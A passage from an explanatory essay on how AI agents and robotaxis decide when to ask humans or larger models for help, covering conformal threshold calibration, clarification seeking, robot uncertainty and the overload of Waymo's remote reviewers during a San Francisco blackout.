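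Farzaneh and Simeone choose both thresholds with a method related to conformal calibration. They test many pairs of thresholds on held-out tasks and keep only those that pass statistical tests for a minimum reward and a maximum share of deferred steps. With at least 90% probability, the chosen pair meets both targets on new tasks, if those tasks come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

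Two of the system's design choices would need to change if the helper were a person. The agent can defer up to 70% of its steps, which would leave a human reviewer doing most of the work. When no pair of thresholds passes the tests, the agent goes back to full reasoning and never defers. This keeps cloud calls within budget, but an oversight system should ask for help more often when its designers can't certify a threshold.

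A human user can often tell the agent what they want, which a larger model can't do. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent gives one number at each step for its confidence in the action and another for its doubt about the request, from 0 for a fully specified goal to 1 when critical details are missing. If this doubt reaches 0.5, the agent must ask the user. A shopping agent might report low confidence because it has many similar shirts to compare or because it doesn't know which colour the customer wants, but only the second is a reason to ask.

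To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in a shopping benchmark and in ALFWorld, so that a goal might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked for clarification, it received the full goal. The measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were justified with the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked. On average across five language models, the two-number method raised F1 on ALFWorld by 73% compared with asking the model for a single confidence score.

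The absolute results are less impressive. Half of the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would catch every incomplete task but need only half of its questions, for an F1 of 0.67. Matsnev's method averaged 0.68 on ALFWorld, where it asked fewer unnecessary questions than such an agent would, and 0.455 on the shopping tasks. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete requests, and most of its questions were about complete ones.

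Even with separate numbers, GPT-5.1 was still overconfident, and its confidence in its actions was higher than its success rate on all five benchmarks in the study. The extra instructions may also have slightly lowered performance, as average task success fell from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent their reasoning on whether the request was complete and did little reasoning about the action. Separating the two kinds of doubt still makes sense because they call for different help, but current models don't report either reliably.

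The same questions arise for robots, whose mistakes can have physical consequences. Lin and colleagues describe KnowNo, a 2023 system that uses conformal prediction to keep a set of plausible plans and asks a person when too many remain. They also cite a benchmark in which robotic agents acted despite uncertainty about what they saw or whether an action was physically possible. A model may produce a useful signal of doubt that the system doesn't use when choosing actions.

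Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into tokens that encode movements. The probabilities of these tokens could trigger a call for human help. But Karli and colleagues' labels mark steps without progress, so a trigger trained on labels like these would detect when a robot is stuck, not whether a person could free it.

### When every car asks at once

Checking with a human also becomes harder when many other agents are doing so at the same time, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars had little trouble at first. As the evening went on, they met more dark traffic signals, and their requests for confirmation increasingly overloaded the people answering them.

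According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative gave California's regulator the same explanation and acknowledged that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a few cases.

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 reviewers, each car asks once per hour of driving, and an answer takes one minute. About 16 requests arrive per minute and the reviewers can handle 20, so a car gets its answer in little more than a minute. In a blackout, each car asks six times as often, after every 10 minutes of driving. The reviewers can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 50 minutes and spends 40 of those minutes stopped, waiting for a reviewer.

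If the same number of extra requests had been spread over a year, nobody would have noticed. Average alarm rates, including those in the million-step calculation, therefore don't show how many reviewers a fleet needs on its worst evening. Surprise alarms are especially likely to arrive together because copies of one model produce high surprise scores on the same inputs, so a blackout, a snowfall or a redesigned website can set off every agent's alarm at once.

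The backlog also delayed people who already knew they needed help. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo linked the slow responses on the hotline to the surge in requests from its cars. A firefighter's call about a car in the way is much stronger evidence that someone should step in than a car's request for help at a dark traffic signal, so a queue ordered by intervention advantage would have put the firefighter's call first.

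Alarms with a common cause also don't need separate answers. One person who knows about a blackout can settle most of the requests at once, and Waymo's remedy is roughly similar. Waymo said it would now send the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars. A company can also act before any alarm goes off. In November 2026, Waymo announced a pause in rides because of a storm forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

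Fewer requests also give people fewer chances to notice exceptions. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could be wrong. If a car has information about the power cut, its surprise signal will be lower at those junctions too.
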